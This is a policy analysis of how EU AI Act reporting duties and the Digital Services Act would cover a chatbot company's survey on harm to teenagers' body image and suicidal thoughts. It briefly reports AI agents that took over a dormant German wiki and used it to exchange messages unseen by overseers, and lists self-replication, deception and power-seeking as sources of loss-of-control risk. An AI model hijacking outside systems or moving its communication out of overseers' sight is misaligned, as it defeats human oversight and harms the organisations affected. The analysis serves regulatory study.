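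The company could still argue that the harm is too mild. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, which explains the term "systemic risk", refers to "serious consequences to public health and safety", and feeling worse about one's body is not always serious. That argument is weaker for the 16 teenagers who traced their suicidal thoughts to the chatbot.

The value chain runs from a model's developer, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people who use them. Whether the harm can spread along this chain depends on its cause. If the model flatters users and encourages them to dwell on their looks, every homework helper or companion app built on it may do the same. If the cause is a notification that brings girls back to the company's own chatbot each evening, the harm will not spread to other companies' products. Survey respondents reported only whether "the chatbot"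 had made things better or worse, so the results don't show which cause was responsible.

### Whether the harm is specific to advanced models

The condition about capabilities is the hardest to meet because only the most advanced models have *high-impact capabilities*. Instagram's researchers got their 2019 results from an app with no such model. The chatbot case assumes the same percentages, so the company could cite its own survey as evidence that an advanced model harms girls no more than a photo feed does.

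The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the chapter support a narrow reading. In a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a page by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, they call the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They wrote the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and they asked the Commission to make clear that it would enforce the duties only for risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

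On that reading, a risk can stop being systemic without becoming smaller. Perhaps only a few companies could at first offer a chatbot able to hold a warm, personal conversation for months. Once many cheaper models can do the same, the ability is no longer at the frontier, even though more teenagers are using models that have it.

But even on the narrow reading, "specific to" cannot mean that only the most advanced models could cause the harm, because that would exclude some of the law's own examples. The recital lists the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content as a systemic risk, and the Code lists intimate images made without consent. Models far below the frontier can produce all of these.

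The recital also states that systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) similarly argues that a model can count as posing systemic risk because of its size and the impact it has through its reach. But that argument is about which models must follow the rules, and it doesn't imply that every harm a popular model causes is a systemic risk.

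On the most plausible reading, which lies in between, a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities if they make the harm materially worse or more likely. The chatbot might meet this test, since a model that remembers a girl's worries and answers them persuasively could affect her more than an older one that gives stock replies. But the more capable model might also give better advice and do less harm.

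A company could find out by randomly assigning users to an advanced model or an older one and giving both groups the same survey. But it would need far more respondents than Instagram had. If 32.5% of the girls using the advanced model and 27.5% of those using the older one would answer "worse", the company would need about 1,300 girls with a body-image problem in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

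Public statements differ on how clearly the Act covers mental health. Brando Benifei, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the Act, said in Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety* that its risk assessment specifically addresses mental health and that the most successful chatbots, such as ChatGPT, fall under it. Future of Life Institute's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act* is more cautious, saying that systemic risks "may include risks to public mental health".

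The Commission has been less explicit about mental health. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution of 26 November 2025* (2026) responds to Parliament's concerns about children online. It recommends the Act as a way to address the risks of AI for minors, but its examples of systemic risk are harmful manipulation and harmful content. These are only examples, so the Commission has not ruled out mental health, though a reply about protecting children would have been a natural place to mention it.

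### What the Code of Practice names

The Code divides risks into those that every signatory must assess and those that a signatory has to look for itself. There are four in the compulsory group:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
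- harmful manipulation.

To find other risks, signatories start from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues list examples that signatories "will draw upon", including "public mental health". A signatory therefore has to consider mental health when it compiles its list of possible systemic risks, but it may then conclude that a particular harm to mental health does not meet the definition.

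The Code does not name emotional dependence on a chatbot, so a signatory that had not already thought of it might overlook it. Dependence could still be part of a risk to public mental health. Some factors that the Code treats as possible sources of systemic risk also seem relevant, including a model's ability to manipulate or persuade, its number of users and the vulnerability of the social environment it affects.

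If the survey fell under harmful manipulation, the company would have less discretion, because it could not leave that compulsory risk off its list. The Code describes the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The description emphasises influence that people cannot reasonably detect over several turns of conversation, and mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics. Teenage users are a large population, age is a protected characteristic in EU law, and a girl may not notice how months of conversation are changing the way she sees herself.

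The word "strategic" is the difficulty, because a chatbot can answer questions about dieting and leave a girl feeling worse without anyone having tried to change her beliefs or behaviour. Emotional dependence fits better, at least where a company has trained its model to keep people talking and the model discourages a lonely teenager from logging off. That would distort her behaviour for a purpose. But the survey covered body image and suicidal thoughts, and would not reveal whether the chatbot had done this. The researchers would have to ask users whether they had tried to cut down, or examine what the chatbot wrote when users said goodbye.

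The Code's definition of loss of control somewhat supports the wider meaning, since a developer arguably cannot "reliably direct" a chatbot that breaks its rules on suicide. But the Code's examples of sources of this risk include self-replication, deception and power-seeking, so the drafters probably meant something more drastic.

### From the survey to the AI Office

The path from a survey to a report has several stages, and the company makes important decisions at each.

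| Stage | What a signatory must do | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Gather information relevant to systemic risks, including from its own products | Which methods are appropriate |
| Identifying risks | Compile a list of possible systemic risks and test them against the definition | Whether harm to teenagers' mental health qualifies |
| Analysing risks | Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is | Whether to express the estimate as a number or in words |
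| Accepting risks | Apply criteria that it has described and justified | How much harm is acceptable |
| Model Report | Send the AI Office its results and its reasons for proceeding | How much of the survey is relevant |
| Public summary | Publish high-level results if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks | Whether publication is necessary |

The Code's examples of monitoring include collecting feedback from users and talking regularly with people whom the model affects. Elsewhere it suggests surveys on how models affect people, "including vulnerable groups", as one way to gather background information on a risk. A survey of teenagers would fit either suggestion, but the Code does not require any one method. A company that had not identified mental health as a risk could reasonably say that its monitoring was for other risks.

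Once the survey exists, however, the company cannot ignore it just because a product team commissioned it for other purposes. When signatories compile their list of risks, they must consider relevant information about the model, including what they have learned since its release. In the chapter's recitals, signatories also recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data are too weak for a complete assessment, so a lack of proof of causation would be a reason to examine the risk further.

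The decision at the identification stage matters most. If the company concludes that harm to body image is not specific to advanced capabilities, it need not analyse the risk, set a limit for it or report an estimate. If it concludes that the harm is specific to them and then finds the risk unacceptable, it must take measures that could include restricting or withdrawing the model. The company therefore has a strong commercial reason to exclude the finding at the identification stage, when it can rely on a real ambiguity in the definition.

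The AI Office would have some means of noticing. The *Model Report*, which a signatory sends by the time it places a model on the market, must describe how the company looked for risks of all five types, including risks to public health. The company must also keep records of its key decisions and be able to show them to the AI Office on request. But the Code does not expressly require the Model Report to list every risk the company rejected and explain why, so an official might read that the company had "considered a wide range of public health risks" and never learn that there was a survey.

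If the company does treat teenagers' mental health as a systemic risk, it can put its estimate in words, such as "moderate", instead of giving a probability. It also sets its own criteria for whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, these must use measurable tiers based at least partly on the model's capabilities, but for other risks the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It might decide, for example, that the risk is acceptable if more girls answer "better" than "worse" across all the problems in the survey. Instagram's results would easily meet that criterion, despite the answers on body image. The company would have to justify the criterion to the AI Office and include a safety margin, so an official could object that good results on loneliness do not cancel out harm to body image.

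The survey would come after the first Model Report, but the Code deals with later evidence better than the state laws do. A signatory must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's acceptability has been "materially undermined". Those grounds can include information suggesting that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, so the survey might well qualify if the first report had claimed that the chatbot posed little risk to teenagers. The company must complete the update within a reasonable time and give it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

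Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. If the last report was from November 2026, the next would be due by May 2027, even if the company did not think the survey important enough for an early update. One of the exceptions is for a model whose capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed. That makes sense for a biological weapons test, since the same model should still give the same answers, but less sense for effects on users, which can build up over months while the model stays the same.

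It is unclear how much of the survey the Model Report would contain. The report must include all relevant results of *model evaluations*, which under the Code can assess a model's effects. But the Code's examples are mostly tests that a company runs on a model, such as benchmarks and attempts to break its safeguards, so a survey of users looks more like monitoring. The report must also include any information relevant to understanding the company's findings on risk. An honest account of a "moderate" risk to mental health would presumably give the percentages and the sample size, though the company might not have to attach the slides.

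Signatories must give the AI Office the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. They must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. There is a good case that publishing the survey would help to mitigate the risk, because parents and doctors could watch for the problem and outside scientists could run a better study. But the Code requires only high-level descriptions of the results. It might be enough for the company to say that it had assessed the risk to young users' mental health as moderate and acceptable, and Haidt and the senators would learn very little from that.

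### What OpenAI and Anthropic assess

The published documents of two signatories suggest that companies do not currently treat harm to users' mental health as a systemic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of its framework under the Code and also serves as its framework under SB 53. It covers only the four compulsory risks. OpenAI says it identifies risks through a holistic process that draws on its own research and outside advice, and that this process has so far led it to these four categories.

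Using one document for both laws is efficient, but it may narrow the European assessment. OpenAI uses "systemic risk" to mean both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. Its definition refers to severe harm, including harm above thresholds similar to California's. The word "including" means other harms could also qualify, but a team that starts from this definition is unlikely to think first of a survey on body image.

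OpenAI's account of harmful manipulation is also narrower than the Code's. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to sway public opinion or undermine democracy, and it does not mention emotional dependence. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and describes no tiers for it, although it describes three each for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for harm that develops over long conversations, and the monitoring could include user surveys if OpenAI chose to look for such harm.

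Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists the same four areas for the company's Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic says it also studies other risks, including child safety and effects on society, but describes this work separately.

Both companies publish some work on mental health, such as OpenAI's estimates of suicidal planning among its users, but they have not presented it as part of their systemic risk assessments. Their confidential Model Reports may contain more, and other signatories may act differently. But if these two companies are typical, a survey like Instagram's would probably stay with the teams that study child safety or well-being unless the AI Office insisted otherwise.

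### Providers that have not signed the Code

Meta had not signed the Code when it came out. Providers that have not signed must still carry out the assessment and show that they comply by other adequate means. The European Commission says that these providers should submit reports on how they intend to comply. Its guidelines suggest that they can do this by comparing their own measures with those in the Code and explaining the gaps.

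In the chatbot case, a provider that had not signed the Code would not have promised to draw on its example of public mental health. But the Act's definition of systemic risk includes public health whether or not a provider signs, and a comparison with the Code would show that the provider had left out mental health. The Commission could then ask why. The provider could answer, as a signatory could, that harm from ordinary conversations is not specific to the most advanced models. Neither side could be sure of winning until the Court of Justice interprets the definition.

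Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, as the Code itself states. Signing makes the clearest difference to what the public might see. A non-signatory has made no commitment to publish a summary of its assessment, so it could tell the Commission everything about the survey and still keep the results from teenagers and their parents.

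## The EU duty to report serious incidents and answer the Commission's requests

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to report *serious incidents*. This duty depends much more on what has happened to someone than on which risks the company considers systemic. A company that has concluded that teenagers' mental health is not a systemic risk may therefore still have to tell the AI Office about a particular teenager who came to harm.

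### The definition and the duty

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or "malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists them as death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

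One victim is enough for a serious incident, whereas the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50. The Act's definition covers an "incident" as well as a malfunction, so a serious incident could happen while a chatbot was working as its developer intended. But the Act does not define "incident", which makes the definition hard to apply to the survey.

Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them". The provider must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

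The definition refers to AI systems, but the duty falls on providers of models. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115* partly resolves this mismatch by describing the duty as applying when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The mismatch hardly matters in the chatbot case, since one company makes both the model and the chatbot. It would matter more if another company had built a companion app on the model, because the model's provider might never see the app's conversations.

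Neither Article 3(49) nor Article 55(1)(c) requires the incident to result from a systemic risk. The company could still argue for that requirement, because the Code of Practice calls for signatories to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. That argument is weak because the recital is about incidents that happen despite a provider's efforts to identify risks, and the AI Office would particularly need to know about a harm that the provider had wrongly ruled out.

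### What signatories of the Code must do

The Act sets no deadline in days. Signatories to the Code have agreed in Commitment 9 to deadlines and to a list of what a report must contain. A provider that has not signed must still report without undue delay, and the AI Office would probably compare its timing with the Code's deadlines.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting an incident to the company or the authorities. A mother who believed that a signatory's chatbot had harmed her daughter could use such a channel.

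A company might check databases such as the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Contributed to Alabama Woman's Suicide* (2026) describes a suit in which the family of Christian Faith Madison, 29, alleges that long interactions with ChatGPT-4o fostered delusions and led to her suicide. The monitor labels the case an incident, but its text is partly AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official views.

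The label doesn't determine whether OpenAI would have to report the death to the EU. Madison was American, and Article 55(1)(c) does not specify whether it covers incidents outside the EU. The transition period for older models probably also applies to GPT-4o, because it came out in 2024.

The deadline for a signatory's initial report depends on the type of harm and runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

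| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The Code expressly includes mental health in the phrase "serious harm to a person's health (mental and/or physical)". The Act mentions only "health", but nothing in it suggests that the word excludes psychiatric illness. The Code does not explain what makes harm serious. Presumably, depression that keeps a girl out of school for months would qualify, but a week of feeling bad about her looks would not.

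The company must report if it establishes that its model directly or indirectly caused the harm, or can "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that it did. Facebook's objection that its research did not measure causal relationships would therefore not be enough to avoid this duty.

The EU reporting duty requires far more than the state laws do. The initial report must give the incident's dates, the harm, the victim or affected group, the chain of events and the evidence of the model's involvement. It must also say what the company has done in response and what it recommends the authorities do. Until the incident is resolved, the company must add information at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolution, it must submit a final report that analyses the root cause, including the user's inputs and the model's outputs.

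On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for serious-incident reports. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025), the template's fields follow the list in Commitment 9, so it probably helps a company fill in a report more than it helps it decide whether to file one. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) discusses serious incidents at more length, but it concerns high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes the duty on general-purpose models.

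### A survey, a group of injured users and a death

The company's duty to report depends on what kind of evidence it has. In the second row of the table below, its researchers have followed up on the survey and identified five girls who went to hospital after hurting themselves.

| What the company learns | Is there an incident? | Is the harm serious? | Is the causal link strong enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
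| A third of girls with a body-image problem say the chatbot made it worse | Doubtful | Usually not | Doubtful, since it rests on the girls' own judgement |
| Five identified users seriously hurt themselves | Yes | Yes | Depends on their conversations |
| One user died, and the family suspects the chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company has good reason to share the suspicion |

The death is the clearest case because the harm is indisputably serious and the company can read the conversations. Under the state laws, a death like the one in *Raine v. OpenAI* would be reportable only if the developer had lost control of its model. The EU definition has no such requirement, so a death can qualify even if the company could have stopped the chatbot.

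A family's accusation would probably not be enough by itself, but transcripts in which the chatbot encouraged suicide would be hard to dismiss. However, the company decides what it suspects, and if it is telling a court that its chatbot did not cause the death, it will be reluctant to tell the AI Office that the chatbot may well have. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this would not bind a court in California. The law firm act legal compares the principle with the EU's rules on reporting data breaches, but adds that it remains to be seen whether it will hold in practice.

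The hard part of the five girls' case is establishing the causal link. If three million teenage girls in the EU use the chatbot, and one in a thousand goes to hospital each year after hurting herself for reasons unrelated to it, that is 3,000 girls a year, or about eight a day. The company cannot reasonably suspect its model every time an injured girl turns out to have an account, so it has to look at what the chatbot wrote. There is little reason to suspect the model if it repeatedly urged a girl to call a helpline, but if it described ways of hurting herself, the 15 days should start as soon as the company knows.

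The Code allows a company to put similar incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period of the first. If five similar injuries occurred within two weeks, the company could therefore report them to the AI Office together, and an official might notice the connection. Injuries spread over a year would normally go in five separate reports.

The survey is the weakest trigger, even though it may describe the most people. On the assumptions used earlier, 390,000 girls in the EU would say that the chatbot had made their body image worse, though none of them need have suffered serious harm. Under the Code's wording, which refers to harm to "a person's health", one girl's hospital admission can set off a 15-day deadline, but many mild harms don't add up to a serious one.

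The best argument for treating the survey as an incident comes from what the report must contain. A company may give approximate start and end dates and may name an "affected group", so the drafters evidently expected that some incidents would affect several people or last more than a day. If the share of girls answering "worse" had jumped after an update to the chatbot, the update could be the incident. Without an event like that, the product is only doing what it normally does. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania has the same problem, because it does not identify anything that happened to them.

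The 16 teenagers who traced their suicidal thoughts to the chatbot make a stronger case for reporting than the girls with body-image problems. Suicidal thoughts can be a serious harm to mental health, and 16 similar accounts might justify a reasonable suspicion. If the survey was anonymous, the company would not know who the teenagers were, but that would not fully excuse it from reporting, because signatories report "to the best of their knowledge" and record what they do not yet know.

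The AI Office might not accept that thoughts alone count as serious harm. Even if it didn't, the answers would resemble what the Code calls a *near miss*, when a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss alone does not oblige a company to report, but it can be a reason to update the Model Report.

### How the survey could become part of a report

The survey is unlikely to trigger a report, but the company might have to include it in a report triggered by something else. Commitment 9 requires the company to report the root cause of a serious incident and any patterns from its monitoring that "can reasonably be assumed to be connected to the serious incident". It gives individual or aggregate data on near misses as an example.

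Suppose the company learns on 1 March that its chatbot encouraged a boy who has since killed himself. It must send an initial report by 11 March, but this need not mention patterns. If it files on 11 March and the incident remains unresolved, it must send an update by 8 April with any further information available. The survey already exists, so the company would have to include the 16 teenagers' answers if they counted as a connected pattern. The AI Office could then learn of those answers less than six weeks after the company learned of the death.

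The company could probably leave the body-image results out of its incident report, because their connection to the boy's death is much weaker. It might have to include them if the victim were a girl with an eating disorder who had talked to the chatbot about dieting. The company could also argue that a product team's survey is not part of its monitoring of systemic risks. That argument would be weak if the survey covered the harm that occurred, but the AI Office could reject it only if it knew the survey existed.

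This shortcoming has already appeared in practice. In September 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about AI agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The agents had written about 18,000 posts over two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the takeover.

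Outsiders can at least see messages on a public wiki, but they cannot see a change in how teenage girls feel about themselves, and the company may be the only one with data on it. The Next Web also points out that the Code has no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways without demonstrable harm. The chatbot case is almost the opposite, because the model may behave as intended while many users report some harm.

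### The Commission's power to ask for documents

Article 91 allows the Commission to request the documentation that providers draw up under Articles 53 and 55. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* shows that the Commission may also request "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether a provider is complying with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 91* page confirms that the article remains in the Act as amended in July 2026.

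The second category could include the survey. The Commission might ask for all research since the model's release on how the model affects users under 18, including internal presentations. The company could reply that harm to body image is not a systemic risk, so the research has no bearing on its compliance. But the Commission can hardly check whether the company was right to exclude that harm without seeing the evidence. The Commission's case for seeing the research would be especially strong against a signatory, which has promised to consider public mental health.

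A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It must also warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the information is insufficient, the AI Office may then evaluate the model.

A company that answered a precise Article 91 request the way Facebook answered the senators in 2021 would risk a fine for incomplete information. The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Facebook in 2018, 3% would have been more than $1.6 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

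The wording of the Commission's request would matter a great deal. If the Commission asks how a company monitors its model after release, the company can truthfully describe its user surveys and leave out the results, unless the Commission also asks for them. Officials therefore have to suspect that useful research exists, or at least ask broadly enough to include it.

The researcher who ran the survey could alert the AI Office through its whistleblower tool, and parents could do so through a complaint tool it has since launched. The scientific panel that advises on general-purpose models can also ask the Commission to send a request, if it gives proper reasons. But someone has to know what to ask, and Tech Policy Press has criticised the AI Office for apparently not involving medical experts in any significant way. Staff time is also limited. Agence Europe put the number working on AI safety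 at 40 of the office's 140 employees.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used this power on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the authority to enforce the rules. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Each request was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

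For some AI systems, a provider may ignore a "simple" request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, however, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that companies have a legal duty to provide what the Commission formally requests. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send another request, after which the company can be fined for not replying.

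The Commission sent two sets of questions. One, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that this set covered how companies protect their models from theft by humans or AI. It also covered how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the way their models are used after release.

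The other set, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some news reports merged the two sets, giving the impression that the Commission had questioned all of these companies about safety.

Virkkunen did not at first name the companies that had received the requests, but at a summit in Dublin in October she disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that those requests followed the summer's attacks by AI agents on outside organisations. According to Euronews, the two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. This suggests that the Office is willing to press a company for more, which the chatbot case would require.

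None of these accounts mentions a question about teenagers or mental health. The question about monitoring comes closest, and a company that surveyed its users might describe the survey in its answer. But the Commission was mainly worried about hacking and the theft of models, so an answer about detecting misuse would probably have satisfied it.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, and receiving one does not mean that a company has broken the law.

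The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Tests there could show how a chatbot answers a girl who asks about dieting, but not how she feels after six months of such answers, so the Commission would still have to rely on the company's research or fund its own.

### What would stay confidential

Under the Code, the AI Office treats information from signatories according to Article 78, the AI Act's confidentiality provision. The signatories' promise to publish summaries of their Model Reports does not cover incident reports. Article 91 also does not require anyone to publish the answers to the Commission's requests.

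The public may learn little from these reports. In the wiki case, the Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report but would not say when, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had reported without undue delay. If the company in the chatbot case filed a report with the survey attached, parents might learn that there had been an incident but nothing about the 16 teenagers.

A parent or journalist in the EU could ask for the survey under the general rules on access to the Commission's documents. The Commission could refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest. The health of millions of teenagers is a good argument for such an interest, but the company would object, and a court dispute could take years.

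Based on what it had read, the Commission could also require the provider to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, could restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the chatbot then stopped discussing dieting with their daughters, parents would notice but might not learn why.

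## Other laws that require reports on harm to users

The AI laws would at most require companies to disclose the chatbot survey to officials, and only under a broad reading of a few definitions. Other laws regulate the product instead of the model. An EU law on large online platforms explicitly covers mental health, and California and New York have laws on companion chatbots. Regulators and courts have also forced companies to hand over research in individual cases.

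### The Digital Services Act and the Instagram slides

The strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission placed Instagram in this group in April 2023. Article 34 of the DSA, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), requires these companies to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

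The DSA defines "systemic risk" differently from the AI Act, with no condition about advanced capabilities. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the relevant category, which includes negative effects on the protection of minors and "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". The word "serious" applies to well-being but not to minors. If the DSA had been in force in November 2019, Facebook could hardly have argued that a survey of teenage girls fell outside it.

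However, the Act does not require a company to attach its research to the assessment. A company could acknowledge that some teenagers compare themselves unfavourably with others on Instagram without including the 32.5% figure. The slides would have been more likely to be disclosed as supporting documents, which a company must keep for at least three years and give to the Commission on request. An independent auditor must also check the company's compliance every year. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* page includes the results of Instagram's risk assessments, the audit reports and Meta's responses to the auditors, though companies may remove confidential information from the public versions.

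The public might have learned something before the leak, depending on the timetable. The first companies under these rules had to assess their risks by August 2023, and most published the results in November 2024, because the Act lets them wait for the auditors. Meta published its 2025 assessments in November 2025. A survey from November 2019 would have belonged in an assessment in August 2020. The public version would have appeared in November 2020 if Meta had followed its 2025 timetable, ten months before the *Journal*'s article, or in November 2021 if it had followed the 2023 timetable, two months after the article.

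Article 40 also lets outside researchers request a company's internal data to study systemic risks, once a national regulator has vetted them. The Commission's detailed rules give the results of tests on new features as an example of such data, and these could include results from a pilot like Project Daisy. Jonathan Haidt might have used this route after his visit in January 2020, but he would have had to describe the data he wanted, and nobody had told him that the survey existed.

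### What Instagram's published assessments say about teenagers

Meta's actual reports suggest how it would have handled the slides in a DSA assessment. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares the 2025 assessments of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok with internal documents from American lawsuits. Meta divides its risks into 22 "problem areas" that match its internal teams, and treats physical and mental well-being as a risk spanning several of them.

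Most of the analysis is about harmful content that users post. According to Facebook's assessment, for example, the company removed 6.8 million pieces of content on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders in the first quarter of 2025 and found 98.9% of them proactively. It is hard to know whether that is a lot for a service with about three billion users. The figure also doesn't cover the problem in the 2019 slides. A girl may feel worse after looking at her friends' best holiday photos, but the photos break no rules, so the company wouldn't remove them.

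The internal documents contain the sort of information that the assessments lack.

| Subject | Meta's 2025 assessments | Internal figures from the lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | No focus on whether they lead to excessive use | A notification started 33% of teenagers' sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. |
| Parental supervision | Describe the tools but not how many people use them | 0.38% of young US users on Instagram had enrolled by March 2025 |
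| Reminders to take a break | Not mentioned | Meta predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use them; 0.4% turned them on |
| Control over recommendations | Present user controls as a safeguard | 0.029% of users used Instagram's "Not Interested" feature over about six months |

An internal presentation also found that 11.7% of American teenagers on Instagram, about 1.5 million people, showed at least one sign of problematic use late at night. These figures need some caution because experts for the people suing Meta selected many of the documents, most of the data concern American users, and some of the studies predate Meta's current protections for teenagers. But the documents show that Meta measures how well its safeguards work, so a lack of data does not explain why the assessments are vague.

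Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found the same weakness in Meta's first assessments, which did not properly consider how the company's own features might encourage harmful use. ECNL (2026), a European nonprofit, reviewed several platforms' reports with a focus on fundamental rights. Each report ran to more than 100 pages, and ECNL found the later ones better organised but not meaningfully more informative.

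If the DSA had applied in 2019, the body-image survey would probably have led Facebook to publish a paragraph about social comparison and a list of Instagram's safety tools. That is more than Facebook told the public at the time. A senator could have quoted the paragraph and asked what evidence supported it.

### The Commission's case against Meta

The Commission can punish a company for a poor assessment, and it is trying to punish Meta for one. It opened formal proceedings over Facebook and Instagram on 16 May 2024, and in 2026 it announced two preliminary findings about minors.

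The first, in April, was about children under 13, whom Meta's terms exclude. According to The Paypers' *EU finds Meta in breach of DSA over minor access failures*, the Commission concluded that Meta's assessment did not properly identify the risks to these children, although evidence suggested that 10–12% of under-13s in the EU used Instagram or Facebook. The investigators used internal documents as well as Meta's reports.

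The second finding, on 10 July, concerned "addictive design", meaning features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. The Commission found that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks of these features to users' physical and mental well-being. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs of Facebook* reports that the Commission also believed Meta had ignored available information about how much time minors spend on the apps at night.

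Meta disputes the July finding. Its spokesman told CNN that the Commission had not accurately accounted for Meta's steps to protect teenagers, such as accounts that let parents block Instagram at night and limit daily use to 15 minutes (Duffy, 2026, *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds*). If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, or more than $12 billion.

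The July finding is about compulsive use, not body image, but its reasoning would apply to the 2019 slides. A company ignores available information if it knows that a third of girls with a body-image problem say its app makes the problem worse, and then leaves this out of its assessment. But the process is slow. The Commission took 26 months after opening the case to reach a preliminary view on addictive design.

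### Whether the DSA covers chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to receive the designation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold for designation. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* says OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing negative effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being.

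The DSA is the most promising law so far for the chatbot case, but one large uncertainty is whether it covers all of ChatGPT's functions. OpenAI could say that its duties cover ChatGPT only as a search engine, and many of the surveyed girls' conversations with the chatbot about their bodies would involve no web search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, but that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service.

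The best argument on the other side is that Article 34 covers risks from a service "and its related systems", which may well include the chat function. A teenager searches and chats in the same box, and the same model produces both responses. It would be odd to assess how a diet plan affects her if ChatGPT found it online but not if ChatGPT wrote it. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission will have powers to examine related systems "where applicable", which leaves open whether the chat function is one of them.

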